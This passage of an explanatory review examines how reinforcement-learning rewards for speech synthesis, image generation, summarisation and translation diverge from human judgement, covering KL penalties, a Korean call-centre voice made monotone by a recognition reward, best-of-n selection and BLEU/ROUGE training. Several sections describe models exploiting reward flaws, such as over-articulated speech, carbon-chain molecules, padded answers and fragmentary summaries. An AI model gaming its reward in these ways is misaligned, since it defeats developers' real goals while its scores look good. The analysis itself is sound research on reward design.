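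reward = α × UTMOS − β × diffusion loss

Despite the title, the feedback came from UTMOS and not directly from people. The formula also averages the loss over audio that the model generates. It therefore lacks the main advantage of a loss on real recordings, which penalizes the model when it stops producing something those recordings contain.

They compared DLPO with several alternatives on 200 new sentences. NISQA, a predictor that the training didn't use, provided a partial check:

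| Training | UTMOS | NISQA | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond imitation | 2.90 | 3.74 | 1.5% |
| UTMOS reward alone | 2.69 | 2.96 | 2.1% |
| UTMOS reward, separate KL penalty | 3.18 | 3.76 | 1.1% |
| UTMOS reward, KL penalty inside the reward | 3.02 | 3.73 | 1.3% |
| UTMOS reward minus diffusion loss (DLPO) | 3.65 | 4.02 | 1.2% |
| Diffusion loss alone | 3.16 | 3.45 | 1.4% |
| Human recordings | 4.20 | 4.37 | 0.99% |

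Training on UTMOS alone lowered the UTMOS score. This was a training failure rather than an exploit of the predictor, which would have raised the score. The ties seem to have helped by stabilizing training. Chen and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty then constrained the model too much. That may be right, but the comparison has only one row for each KL method, and a weaker penalty might have closed some of the gap.

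Eleven people compared 20 pairs of readings from the original model and an earlier version of the DLPO model. They judged the DLPO reading better in 67% of comparisons, worse in 14% and about the same in 19%. This is good evidence that the training improved this voice, which the model had learned from 24 hours of recordings of one woman. The listeners didn't hear the KL versions, so their judgments don't show whether the diffusion loss works better than a KL penalty.

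### Images with and without the KL penalty

The cleanest comparison comes from image generation. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards, with and without a KL penalty. The first reward was for showing the right objects in the right number, colours and positions, and the second was for spelling text in the picture correctly. The third was PickScore, a learned model of which pictures people prefer. They also measured image quality automatically with DeQA on a separate set of prompts, where the original model scored 4.07.

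| Reward | Task score before training | After, no KL | After, with KL | Image quality, no KL | Image quality, with KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.01 |
| Spelling | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 3.66 | 4.06 |
| PickScore | 21.72 | 23.41 | 23.31 | 4.16 | 4.22 |

For objects and spelling, the penalty preserved image quality and barely lowered the task score. Without it, nothing in the reward discouraged ugly pictures, since a picture can contain four correctly placed giraffes and still be ugly. With PickScore as the reward, quality did not decline even without the penalty, probably because PickScore measures much the same thing as the quality scores. However, without the penalty, the model settled on one style and produced nearly the same picture each time for a given prompt.

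Liu and colleagues found that stopping training early is not equivalent to using the penalty, because the penalised model eventually reached the full task score without losing quality, though it needed longer training. Some prompts still produced pictures that exploited the reward. The quality scores were all automatic, so people might have judged the loss of quality to be larger or smaller.

Wang and colleagues use the same kind of objective, including the KL penalty, for speech in FlowTTS-GRPO. *SpeechGym* (2026), which trains voice agents to complete tasks in conversation, removes the KL penalty by setting β to zero. It instead relies on GRPO's limit on each update and trains only a small add-on to the network, leaving the part that produces the voice unchanged.

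### How strong should the tie be?

If training with a KL penalty runs until nothing more can be gained, the result has a simple form. Each output's new probability is proportional to

reference probability × e^(reward/β)

Jaques and colleagues derived a version of this rule for choosing notes. The rule makes the trade-off easy to calculate. Suppose 70% of a speech model's readings are flat and get a reward of 0.6, 29.9% are lively and get 0.7, and 0.1% get 1.0 because they contain a strange over-articulation that the scoring networks overrate.

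| β | Flat | Lively | Over-articulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.0% | 29.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 67.8% | 32.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 44.7% | 51.9% | 3.5% |
| 0.05 | 11.9% | 37.5% | 50.6% |
| 0.02 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

With a strong penalty, training causes no harm but improves the readings very little. As the penalty weakens, lively readings become more common, but over-articulated ones increase faster and eventually displace them. No value of β raises the share of lively readings above about 56%. To do better, the developer has to correct the reward so that over-articulation no longer scores highest.

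Jonason and colleagues' piano model followed a similar course. When they trained it for 1,000 steps instead of 200, predicted enjoyment rose further and the pieces became more alike. Removing the KL penalty as well raised predicted enjoyment again and reduced variety further. They didn't play pieces from these versions to listeners, so it is unknown whether or when actual enjoyment began to fall.

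A strong tie to the reference model also doesn't prevent a trick that is likely under that model. Jaques and colleagues applied their method to a model that writes chemical formulas for possible drugs. It began producing long chains of carbon atoms, written as "CCCCC" and so on, which scored extremely well on one part of the reward. Carbon is very common in real molecules, so the tie to the reference model did little to discourage these chains. The team had to add a penalty for them by hand. Even then, the model tended to produce simple molecules, and a standard measure of resemblance to real drugs fell from 0.68 to 0.42.

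### What reinforcement learning can't add

With a KL penalty, the formula for the new probabilities multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward, so an output that the reference model never produces stays at zero. Removing the penalty doesn't solve this, because GRPO can only score outputs that the model produces. If one output in ten has a desirable quality, 57% of groups of eight will contain at least one example, compared with fewer than 1% if one output in a thousand has it.

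GRPO's limit on updates also slows the growth of rare patterns. With a limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.6 on one batch, but only from 0.001 to 0.0012. The *GLM-TTS Technical Report* (2025) therefore allows larger increases than decreases, and credits this change with making the speech more human-like.

Sequence Tutor's results fit this account. Notes in motifs were uncommon in the original melodies, at 5.9%, and training raised them to about 75%. Notes in repeated motifs were almost absent, at 0.007%, and rose to at most 0.11%, although the reward encouraged them too. The delay before the reward for repeating a motif may also have limited this increase.

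Reinforcement learning can still produce outputs that appear nowhere in the data, by combining familiar parts in new ways. Liu and colleagues trained their image model to draw two to four objects, and its accuracy at drawing five or six rose from 13% to 48%. But the original model could already do this sometimes, so training had an existing ability to strengthen.

A speech developer who wants whispering therefore needs whispered recordings before a reward for whispering can do much. Xiang and colleagues finish the imitation stage with a selected set of cleaner, more expressive recordings before they begin reinforcement learning. But if a developer selects recordings with a MOS predictor that wrongly gives whispers low scores, the model will rarely whisper, and a later reward for whispering will have almost nothing to reinforce.

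## Rewards that leave out what listeners care about

Reinforcement learning can make a model worse at what it already does well. This risk is greatest for qualities that listeners notice but the reward doesn't measure. The best-documented case in speech is prosody, where rewarding recognition accuracy made a natural-sounding voice nearly monotone.

### Misspecification and omission

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call a reward misspecified if it ranks any outputs differently from the developers' real goal. For example, listeners might prefer reading A to reading B, but the reward gives B an equal or higher score. One such pair is enough, so almost every hand-designed speech reward meets the definition. In practice, it matters more how often such pairs come up in training and how much listeners mind the result.

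A reward can rank two readings in the wrong order because it weights a quality wrongly, measures it badly, or omits it. Suppose listeners prefer a lively reading with one slurred word to a flat reading with none, but the reward scores the flat one higher. If the reward has a term for liveliness, raising its weight may fix the order. If the speech recogniser mistranscribed a word that people understand easily, a better recogniser may fix it. Neither repair is enough if the reward omits liveliness and measures only recognition accuracy. There is no liveliness term to weight more heavily, and the flat reading would score at least as well even if a perfect human typist replaced the recogniser.

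Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, classify omission differently, as a kind of "ontological" error in which the reward uses the wrong measures for a concept. They trained simulated agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards and measured the true goal separately. One agent set social-distancing rules in an epidemic, with a reward that ignored the political consequences. Another gave insulin to a patient, with a reward that ignored the cost of treatment. Both did worse on the true goal as a result. Of the four rewards whose only flaw was a wrong weight, one clearly lowered the true score, and another did so after very long training. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but they show that a misspecified reward is sometimes harmless.

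### Why training gives up the missing quality

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that under certain conditions, training reduces unmeasured qualities to their lowest possible values. In their model, people value several qualities, and a limit on the total means that beyond some point, more of one quality requires less of another. The score rises with some of the qualities and ignores the rest. As long as an ignored quality is above its minimum, reducing it slightly makes room for more of a scored quality, which raises the score. Therefore, if optimisation settles on a final state, every ignored quality must be at its minimum.

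For example, suppose a voice has clarity x and liveliness y, neither below zero, with the limit x² + y² ≤ 100, and listeners value the sum of the two. A voice that starts with 6 of each has a value of 12. Training on clarity alone can first raise clarity to 8 without changing liveliness, which brings the value to 14. After that, clarity can only increase if liveliness falls, and training ends with clarity at 10 and liveliness at 0. The value is then 10, lower than at the start.

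The result depends on a trade-off between what the reward measures and what it leaves out. If a recogniser transcribed lively and flat speech equally well, a recognition reward wouldn't push the voice in either direction. Real training also stops early, and a KL penalty may limit how much it changes the voice. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), which builds on the same model, finds conditions under which even a score that covers everything people care about can lead to catastrophic results.

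### A call-centre voice that went flat

In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025) tested a recognition reward on a Korean call-centre voice. They started from Llasa-1B, an open speech model, continued its training on 36,000 hours of Korean speech, and fine-tuned it on 18 hours of one woman's conversations with customers. They then trained this model with GRPO on 1.6 million texts.

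The reward combined two scores. One falls as the character error rate (CER) rises. The other is based on the negative log-likelihood, which is low when the recogniser considers the intended text probable given the audio. With c for CER, ℓ for the negative log-likelihood, and constants τ that set how steeply each score falls, the two scores are

U_c = 1 − tanh(τ_c × c)

U_ℓ = e^(−ℓ/τ_ℓ)

and the reward is their weighted harmonic mean:

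R = 1 / (0.6/U_c + 0.4/U_ℓ)

The formula has no term for pitch, rhythm or stress, and changing the 0.6 and 0.4 weights would only alter the balance between two measures of how recognisable the words are.

For the test, the models read 50 sentences based on real calls. Twenty-seven listeners aged 20 to 60 cast 596 votes in blind pairwise comparisons, choosing the clip that sounded more natural "in terms of pitch and prosodic flow" or declaring a tie. The last column of the table shows the expected win rate against the starting model, calculated from each Elo gap.

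| Model | CER | Elo rating | Expected wins against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.90% | 1150 | – |
| GRPO, recognition reward | 2.20% | 754 | 9% |
| GRPO, with speaker similarity added | 42.63% | 879 | 17% |
| DPO, round one | 5.80% | 1097 | 42% |
| DPO, round two | 3.60% | 1190 | 56% |
| DPO, round three | 3.30% | 1064 | 38% |
| Supertone | 2.98% | 1047 | 36% |
| ElevenLabs | 4.74% | 955 | 25% |
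| GPT-4o-mini-tts | 2.91% | 849 | 15% |

GRPO produced the lowest error rate of all the systems but also the lowest rating. The voice's pitch varied less than the starting model's, and Shin and colleagues describe the result as near-monotone. The voice became only slightly more accurate, with the error rate falling from 2.90% to 2.20%. If the test sentences average 30 characters, that is about ten fewer errors in 1,500 characters.

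The experiment doesn't show why the pitch flattened, but the likelihood score is a plausible cause. A good model reads most sentences without recognition errors, and in those cases CER can't distinguish between the readings in a group. In *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text-to-Speech with Large Language Models*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) used the same formula and plotted both scores for about 8,000 readings. The CER score was a perfect 1 in most cases, while the likelihood score still varied.

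Suppose two readings of a sentence both have a CER score of 1, but the recogniser gives the flat one a likelihood score of 0.80 and the lively one 0.76. Their rewards are 0.909 and 0.888. In a group of two, standard GRPO turns these into advantages of 1 for the flat reading and −1 for the lively one. If the recogniser usually gives flat speech a higher likelihood, training on many sentences pushes the model towards flat speech. This explanation is somewhat uncertain because the paper also describes the likelihood as an average "per generated token". If those are the speech model's own audio tokens, the reward favoured typical speech directly.

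### Adding speaker similarity

Shin and colleagues tried to bring back the variation by adding speaker similarity to the harmonic mean, with weights of 0.5 for CER, 0.3 for likelihood and 0.2 for similarity. Speaker similarity measures whether the voice is the right one, and a person's voice stays recognisable even when it is flat. CER jumped to 42.63%, though a few runaway readings that continued past the end of the text could account for most of that. If five of the 50 readings each added four times as many characters as the text contained, they would raise CER by 40 percentage points.

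Listeners still rated this model 125 points above the version trained on recognition alone, which corresponds to winning about two thirds of comparisons between the two. They were asked about pitch and flow, not accuracy, so they may have ignored the extra sounds. A caller who had to listen to those sounds would probably choose differently.

### Three rounds of human preferences

As a remedy, the team used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward function. For each pair, DPO compares how the probabilities of the two readings have changed since the start of the round:

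m = ln(new/old probability of the preferred reading) − ln(new/old probability of the rejected reading)

Training lowers −ln(1/(1 + e^(−βm))), which pushes m up strongly at first and more weakly as m grows. With a larger β, the push weakens at smaller values of m. Because m compares new probabilities with old ones, the formula also limits how far the model moves from its starting point.

In each of three rounds, the current model produced new readings, people labelled 200 preference pairs, and DPO trained the model on them. Shin and colleagues conclude that this restored the prosody listeners like, but the first round started from the original fine-tuned model, whose prosody GRPO had never flattened, so there was nothing to restore. All three DPO models scored far above the GRPO model, but only the round-two model was rated higher than the starting model. They write that the rating "rises"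 to 1096.5 in round one, but it fell by 54 points. All three DPO models also made more recognition errors than the starting model, which was already ahead of the three commercial systems.

The team suggests that the rating peaked in round two because the model's readings became more alike, so it learned less from later pairs. That could explain why progress stopped, but not why the rating then dropped by 126 points. The model may have overfitted to 200 pairs, or the ratings may be noisy.

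### What 596 votes can support

The paper gives no uncertainty intervals for the ratings. If the votes were spread evenly over the nine rated systems, each system took part in about 132 comparisons. The gap between two systems is then uncertain by at least 80 points either way, assuming the votes are independent. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each listener voted about 22 times and votes from the same listener may be correlated.

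The 396-point loss under GRPO is far outside this range. Listeners' taste in voices can't explain it either, because both models use the same woman's voice. The 40-point gain in round two of DPO is well inside the range. If the starting model and all three DPO models were equally good, at least one of the three DPO rounds would still score above the starting model three times in four. The study is therefore strong evidence that the recognition reward harmed this voice, but weak evidence that two rounds of DPO, with 400 preference pairs in total, improved it.

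It is also a single training run in one language. Standard Korean doesn't use pitch to tell words apart, so a model can flatten its pitch and still be understood. Mandarin does, so a monotone Mandarin voice would presumably lose some recognition accuracy. A recognition reward might then preserve some of the pitch variation, though probably not the part that conveys interest or sympathy.

### The same reward with better results

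This reward doesn't always do harm. Using the same formula and weights of 0.6 and 0.4, Liu and colleagues trained CosyVoice2 on 4,000 sentences in Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean. Ten native speakers per language rated 30 clips from each model for overall naturalness. The trained model's mean opinion score (MOS) was significantly higher in all four languages, and in English it rose from 4.22 to 4.43. Liu and colleagues also trained Llasa-1B, the model behind the Korean voice. Its English error rate fell from 4.95% to 2.17%, but its naturalness ratings did not improve significantly.

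Several differences could explain the contrast. Training for the Korean voice used 400 times as many texts. Liu and colleagues used a KL penalty of 0.1, while the Korean study mentions none for GRPO. In CosyVoice2, a separate stage that GRPO didn't train fills in much of the acoustic detail. CosyVoice2 also had more room to improve. Training reduced its Korean CER from 8.58% to 6.16%, and fixing word errors that people notice can easily outweigh a slight loss of expression. The Korean listeners judged only pitch and flow, so a gain in clarity would have had little effect on their judgments.

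The results resemble the example of the imaginary voice, where training on clarity helps until it starts to reduce liveliness. Cai and colleagues found a third outcome, in which a training stage with rewards based on word error rate (WER) and speaker similarity left listeners' ratings about the same. Nobody has measured listeners' preferences at regular points during one long run, which would show whether the same voice first improves and then declines.

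### The argument that prosody can't be checked

The title of the Korean study makes a broader claim than its experiment can test. The argument for it runs roughly as follows:

1. People can read the same sentence well in many different ways.
2. No single recording can therefore serve as the correct answer.
3. Automatic measures that don't need a recording are poor at judging prosody.
4. So a program can't reliably reward good prosody, and people have to judge it.

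A sentence can usually be read aloud well in many ways. Speech researchers call this the "one-to-many problem", as *Evaluating Text-to-Speech Synthesis from a Large Discrete Token-based Speech Language Model* (2024) explains. "Your appointment is on Tuesday" can stress the day, the person or the fact, and each version suits a different conversation. But some parts of prosody have a right answer. Japanese words have patterns of high and low pitch, and *Investigating Human-Model Discrepancies in Speech Quality Assessment via Acoustic and Prosodic Perturbations* (2026) notes that native listeners especially notice mistakes in these patterns. A program could check them against a dictionary.

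Using one recording as the answer penalises good alternatives, but it may still be useful where the recording fits a specific situation. *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026) uses this approach for role-play speech. Its reward compares the style of each reading with a real recording and subtracts a penalty for recognition errors. The reward falls to zero if the character error rate passes a limit, so "expressive gibberish" gets no reward. The paper also reports that focusing on content alone typically makes speech flat, which is consistent with the Korean result.

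The doubts about automatic measures mostly concern general predictors of speech quality. *Objective Evaluation of Prosody and Intelligibility in Speech Synthesis via Conditional Prediction* (2025) notes that these predictors often have problems with generalisation and reliability. *Investigating Human-Model Discrepancies in Speech Quality Assessment via Acoustic and Prosodic Perturbations* starts from the hypothesis, based on earlier evidence, that they are less sensitive to prosodic errors than listeners are. A program written only to find misplaced breaks might still work despite these problems with general predictors.

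The conclusion is therefore too strong. Even if many readings of a sentence are good, many others are plainly bad, and a program may be able to recognise some of the bad ones. That can be enough for GRPO, which only compares readings with each other.

### Rewards for pauses

In *Multi-Reward GRPO for Stable and Prosodic Single-Codebook TTS LLMs at Scale*, Zhong, Yang and Wang (2025) wrote a reward that accepts several pause patterns for the same text. Before training, they gave the language model DeepSeek-R1 a few examples and had it propose plausible patterns for each text. "She looked up the word in the dictionary" could have no pause, one pause before "in", or another after "She". During training, a recogniser finds the silences in each reading, and hand-written rules convert their lengths into pause marks. The reading earns 1 if its marks match any of the proposed patterns and 0 otherwise.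 A reading with a pause after "looked" and another after "up the" would earn 0.

They added this reward last, after four others, and measured the mean opinion score (MOS) at each step:

| Rewards used to train Llasa | MOS, Chinese | MOS, English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.68 | 3.57 |
| Recognition and speaker similarity | 3.77 | 3.69 |
| + length | 3.81 | 3.75 |
| + predictability of tokens | 4.01 | 3.90 |
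| + pauses | 4.25 | 4.12 |

The pause reward brought the largest single gain in both languages. The evidence is promising but limited, because the paper describes only ten raters for its main listening test and gives no confidence intervals for these scores. The table also shows the pause reward's effect only when it is added to the other rewards.

Two other rows are relevant to the Korean result. Rewarding recognition and similarity together slightly raised the ratings here, on a larger Llasa model. The predictability reward, which penalises the model for being too uncertain about its next token, raised them further, although one might expect it to make speech flatter. Listeners apparently disliked some of the variation it removed. More varied prosody isn't always better, so a developer can't judge the loss from pitch statistics alone.

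Because the match is all-or-nothing, a nearly perfect reading of a long sentence would often earn no reward. If a reading gets each pause decision right 90% of the time, independently, it matches the pattern in 73% of sentences with three decisions but only 35% of those with ten. The proposed patterns also come from a model given only the text, and the paper does not report having listeners check them.

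M5-TTS, by Li and colleagues, gives partial credit and doesn't need proposed patterns. A program measures the silence between each pair of neighbouring characters. A gap with no punctuation passes if it is shorter than a set limit, and a gap at a punctuation mark passes if it is neither too short nor too long. The reward is the share of gaps that pass. In a sentence with 19 gaps, a reading that doesn't pause at one comma and hesitates once in the middle of a word scores 17/19, or 0.89.

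This rule catches stumbles and rushed commas, but it relies on punctuation alone to decide where pauses belong. A speaker might reasonably pause before "in the dictionary", where there is no comma. DeepSeek-R1's patterns allow that pause, but the M5-TTS rule would mark it as a fault if it exceeded the limit.

There are no listener results for the M5-TTS pause reward. Li and colleagues judged naturalness with VoiceJudge, their own model trained on about 100,000 human preference pairs. It ranked M5-TTS above a rival system in about 85% of 311 comparisons. Because this compared two different systems, Li and colleagues say their tests don't isolate the effect of the pause reward. Xiang and colleagues also reward pause timing, alongside a term meant to discourage mechanical speech.

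### Emphasis and pitch

Emphasis is easier to check when the text specifies which words to stress. In *EmphTTS*, Li, Silas and colleagues (2026) marked those words with asterisks and used a detector to find which words a reading actually stressed. Their reward adds speaker similarity and balanced accuracy, then subtracts three times the word error rate. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of marked words that the detector classifies as stressed and the share of unmarked words that it classifies as unstressed. If one word in ten is marked, a reading that stresses nothing gets nine in ten words right but scores only 50%, so the model gains little from reading that way.

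GRPO trained only the part of the system that chooses the length of the whole clip. In a test with 25 participants, listeners preferred the emphasis of the trained version in 43.7% of comparisons and that of the same system before GRPO in 30.0%, with the rest tied. They preferred the trained version to a simpler supervised version without the length-choosing part by 35.5% to 32.5%, a difference that could be chance. Ratings of how human the speech sounded were nearly the same before and after GRPO. The reward therefore improved emphasis, as it was designed to, without obviously making other qualities worse, but much of the system's ability to stress a word had already come from supervised training.

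These rewards mostly measure timing. A monotone voice that pauses correctly can earn the full pause reward, so neither pause rule would have detected what the Korean listeners disliked. Learned rewards can have a similar gap. Cai and colleagues trained their critic partly on recordings with shortened pauses, and they acknowledge that these examples don't train it on pitch or loudness in the same targeted way.

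An engineer could add a minimum pitch range to the reward, and the flattened call-centre voice might well have failed that check. But a voice that rises and falls at random could pass it. Scoring the melody itself would require knowing which word the pitch should rise on. That depends on what the speaker means and what the other person has just said, which often can't be determined from the text of a single sentence.

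## Why agreement with human ratings does not make a good reward

Developers often defend a reward by showing that it agrees with human ratings. *Open Rubric System* (2026), for example, describes a reward that judges a language model's answers against written criteria. Before using it for reinforcement learning, the developers compared its judgements with human preferences on four collections of answer pairs, where it did better than strong learned reward models. The check is sensible, since a reward that disagrees with people from the start is unlikely to help. But it is tempting to draw a stronger conclusion from it:

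1. The measure agrees with human ratings.
2. Training raises the measure.
3. Therefore, training raises human ratings.

The conclusion follows only if the measure also agrees with people on the outputs that training produces. The evidence for premise 1 doesn't show this, because it comes from a fixed collection of outputs that people have already rated. Training produces different outputs and favours those that score highly.

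*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longer of two chatbot answers matched people's choices 65.1% of the time. Length would still be a poor reward. Among ordinary answers, the longer one often contains more useful detail, but a model rewarded for length can pad its answers without adding any.

### The best of 100 outputs

Even without padding or other new tricks, choosing outputs by their scores also selects for errors in the scores. Suppose that

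score = quality + error

where quality and error are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). Score and quality then correlate at 1/√2, or 0.71. If a model generates 100 outputs and a program keeps the one with the highest score, that output has an expected score of about 3.5 but an expected quality of only about 1.8. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of any high score. A perfect judge choosing from the same 100 outputs would get a quality of 2.5.

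The measure also looks much worse if people rate only its highest-scoring outputs. Among the top 1% by score, its correlation with quality is about 0.30. The scores in this group are all similar, so they are little help in identifying the best output.

Still, quality in this example keeps rising as the program chooses from more outputs. The outcome is very different if the measure sometimes makes a very large error. Suppose one output in 1,000 is very bad, with a quality of −3, but the measure gives it a score of 10.

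| Outputs to choose from | Expected score, no failures | Expected quality, no failures | Expected quality, rare failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −1.05 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | −3.00 |

When errors are normally distributed, a very high score usually means that quality and error are both fairly high. When errors are rare but huge, a very high score is most likely the result of a huge error. Such an error seldom appears among 10 outputs but almost always appears among 10,000, and a program that chooses the highest-scoring output will then pick the one with the error.

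A conventional comparison with human ratings would hardly reveal the problem. The failures lower the correlation only from 0.71 to 0.67, and a study of 500 randomly chosen outputs would have a 61% chance of including none of them.

GRPO selects only mildly within each group of outputs, but thousands of mild selections add up to a strong one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) compared reinforcement learning with picking the best of many outputs, using learned reward models. When the two methods reached the same average reward, people judged their outputs similar in quality. The example is therefore a reasonable guide to training, though it leaves out the new kinds of output that training can discover.

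### A higher BLEU score for Google's translations

Researchers in text generation ran into this problem years before speech developers did. They had two easily computed measures, BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries, which count the words and phrases an output shares with a reference text, usually written by a person. BLEU mainly measures how much of the output appears in the reference, and penalises outputs that are too short. ROUGE was designed to measure how much of the reference appears in the output.

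*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a translator that learned first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. BLEU works poorly on single sentences, so Google used a variant called GLEU as the reward. GLEU is the share of the output's sequences of one to four words that occur in the reference, or the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the output, whichever is lower.

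Suppose the reference is "the ship leaves at nine", which contains 14 sequences of one to four words. The translation "the ship leaves at ten" shares 10 of them and scores 0.71. The translation "the boat departs at nine" shares only 4 and scores 0.29, although it has the same meaning as the reference.

For English to French, reinforcement learning raised the BLEU score of Google's best system, a combination of eight models, from 40.35 to 41.16. Human raters scored both versions' translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6, and the average fell from 4.46 to 4.44. Google suggested that the sample may have been too small, that the gain in BLEU may have been too small for people to notice, or that BLEU may not match what raters see as quality. Google left reinforcement learning out of its next experiments, which used data from its translation service.

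BLEU scores had been consistent with the same raters' scores when the difference between systems was larger. An older phrase-based system scored 37.0 on BLEU and 3.87 with the raters, both well below the new system's scores. If ratings had kept rising with BLEU at that rate, reinforcement learning would have raised them by about 0.14 points. Five hundred sentences would probably have been enough to detect that gain, assuming that the rating difference between two translations of a sentence has a standard deviation of about one point. A small sample is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

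### Summaries trained on ROUGE

In Google's experiment, the reward seems to have done no harm. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) got a worse result with news summaries in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*. They trained one model by imitation, then trained it further in two ways, with ROUGE as the only reward and with a mixture of ROUGE and the imitation objective. For 100 articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that two texts share, and ROUGE-L, which served as the reward, measures the longest series of words that both contain in the same order.

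| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward alone | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| ROUGE and imitation | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained on ROUGE alone had the highest overlap with the reference summaries, but its summaries were by far the least readable. They often trailed off into fragments, such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." The summary with those fragments scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the imitation model's summary of the same article scored 41.6. A fragment can still contain words from the reference, and ROUGE does not penalize unfinished sentences.

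ROUGE scores and readers' judgments both favored the mixed model over the imitation model. They conflicted in both comparisons with the model trained on ROUGE alone. A researcher who had tested ROUGE on only the imitation and mixed models would have found perfect agreement, and might have decided ROUGE was safe to train on.

### Agreement on systems and on single outputs

ROUGE had a good reputation because researchers mostly used it to compare whole systems. Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, tested it on single summaries instead, using human ratings of five summaries for each of 500 news articles. ROUGE-1 had a correlation of only 0.29 with the ratings. They counted a summary as good if its average rating was at least 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, and among the top two for its article. Only 39% of the summaries that ROUGE-1 scored as good met this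 standard. None of the other 11 measures they tried, including BLEU, reached 50%.

ROUGE can still rank systems well because, as with DNSMOS, averaging removes much of the error. In the score-plus-error example, a correlation of 0.29 means that the standard deviation of the error is 3.3 times that of quality. Averaging over 500 articles reduces the error from 3.3 to 0.15, which is small enough to tell apart two systems that differ noticeably in quality. GRPO compares single outputs, so averaging does not reduce the error in its comparisons.

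Averaging also cancels only errors that differ from article to article. If ROUGE favours long summaries and a system has learned to write them, its scores will be too high on every article. Böhm and colleagues seem to have found such a case when they compared three systems that build summaries by copying sentences. The systems had ROUGE-1 scores of 41.5, 40.0 and 39.6, but five readers rated their summaries of 30 articles in the opposite order, with averages of 1.66, 2.27 and 2.52 out of 3. The system with the highest ROUGE score wrote the longest summaries and sometimes repeated itself, which readers disliked. The systems differed in more than their rewards, so the reward alone may not explain the reversal.

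A cleaner comparison used the summariser from *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (Chen and Bansal, 2018). One part selects sentences and another rewrites them, and reinforcement learning trains only the selector. Böhm and colleagues replaced its ROUGE reward with a network trained on the human ratings, whose scores correlated with those ratings at about 0.5. ROUGE-1 fell from 40.9 to 39.2, but the average rating from three readers rose from 1.75 to 2.20. The readers judged summaries of only 20 articles, though the difference in ratings was statistically significant.

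Böhm and colleagues conclude that a good evaluation metric and a good reward have different requirements. A metric has to rank outputs across the whole range of quality, while a reward mostly has to distinguish the best outputs from mediocre and bad ones. A measure that easily separates gibberish from good prose may score well as a metric and still not help a competent model improve.

### Agreement that disappears as summaries improve

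Stiennon and colleagues measured this effect while training models to summarise Reddit posts with a reward model learned from human comparisons. For pairs of summaries from the same generator, they measured how often ROUGE and the reward model each gave the higher score to the summary a human labeller preferred.

| Generator of the summaries | ROUGE and a labeller | Reward model and a labeller | Two labellers |
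|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, imitation | 57.7% | 70.8% | 68.6% |
| Larger model, imitation | 56.9% | 69.7% | 70.8% |
| Larger model, human feedback | 49.9% | 62.3% | 60.4% |

On the improved model's summaries, ROUGE agreed with the labellers 49.9% of the time, no better than chance. The labellers also agreed less with one another, presumably because the summaries had become more alike in quality, and this explains part of ROUGE's drop. But it doesn't seem to explain all of it. On the larger imitation model's summaries, ROUGE's agreement with the labellers exceeded chance by about a third as much as the labellers' agreement with one another did. The same proportion on the improved model would have given ROUGE about 53%. The measured figure has a standard error of 2.1 points, so the shortfall is suggestive but not conclusive.

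Stiennon and colleagues also used ROUGE to pick the best of up to 2,048 summaries. As the number of candidates grew, human preference for the chosen summary peaked early and then fell. The peak was much lower than with any of their learned reward models.

Part of ROUGE's problem was the quality of the reference summaries. On news articles, labellers gave the references 5.54 out of 7 and the article's first three sentences 6.23. Much of the gap came from length, but the three sentences still scored slightly higher after a correction for it. The references were highlights from news sites, and some left out a key point that readers of the site would have seen in the headline. A model that learns to match these references also learns to leave out such points.

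The same pattern appears in machine translation. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu, Yoo and Ha, 2021) cites an analysis of a 2019 translation contest in which nearly all automatic measures had no correlation with human judgement, or a negative one, when only the few best systems were compared. A developer who starts from an already good model faces much the same problem.

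### When BLEU falls and translations don't get worse

A measure can also fall while people see no loss. Shu and colleagues trained translation models on BLEURT, a network that had learned to predict human ratings of translations. For Japanese to English, BLEURT rose from 0.154 to 0.202 while BLEU fell from 28.81 to 20.75, a severe drop by the usual standards of translation research.

Across three language pairs, human judges thought the BLEURT-trained model covered more of the original meaning in 23% of cases and less in 17%, and rated the rest as ties. That is about 35 wins against 25 losses, a difference that could easily be chance. The judges saw almost no difference in accuracy of meaning and none in fluency. For Japanese alone, they were almost evenly split on all three measures. The study is therefore weak evidence that training on BLEURT improved the translations, but good evidence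 that a large fall in BLEU does not necessarily mean worse translations.

BLEURT, a learned metric, could give very different scores to two translations that differed only in a rare surname, although neither was clearly better. Training on such a metric replaces the errors of word counting with errors that are harder to predict.

### Rewards for open-ended text since 2025

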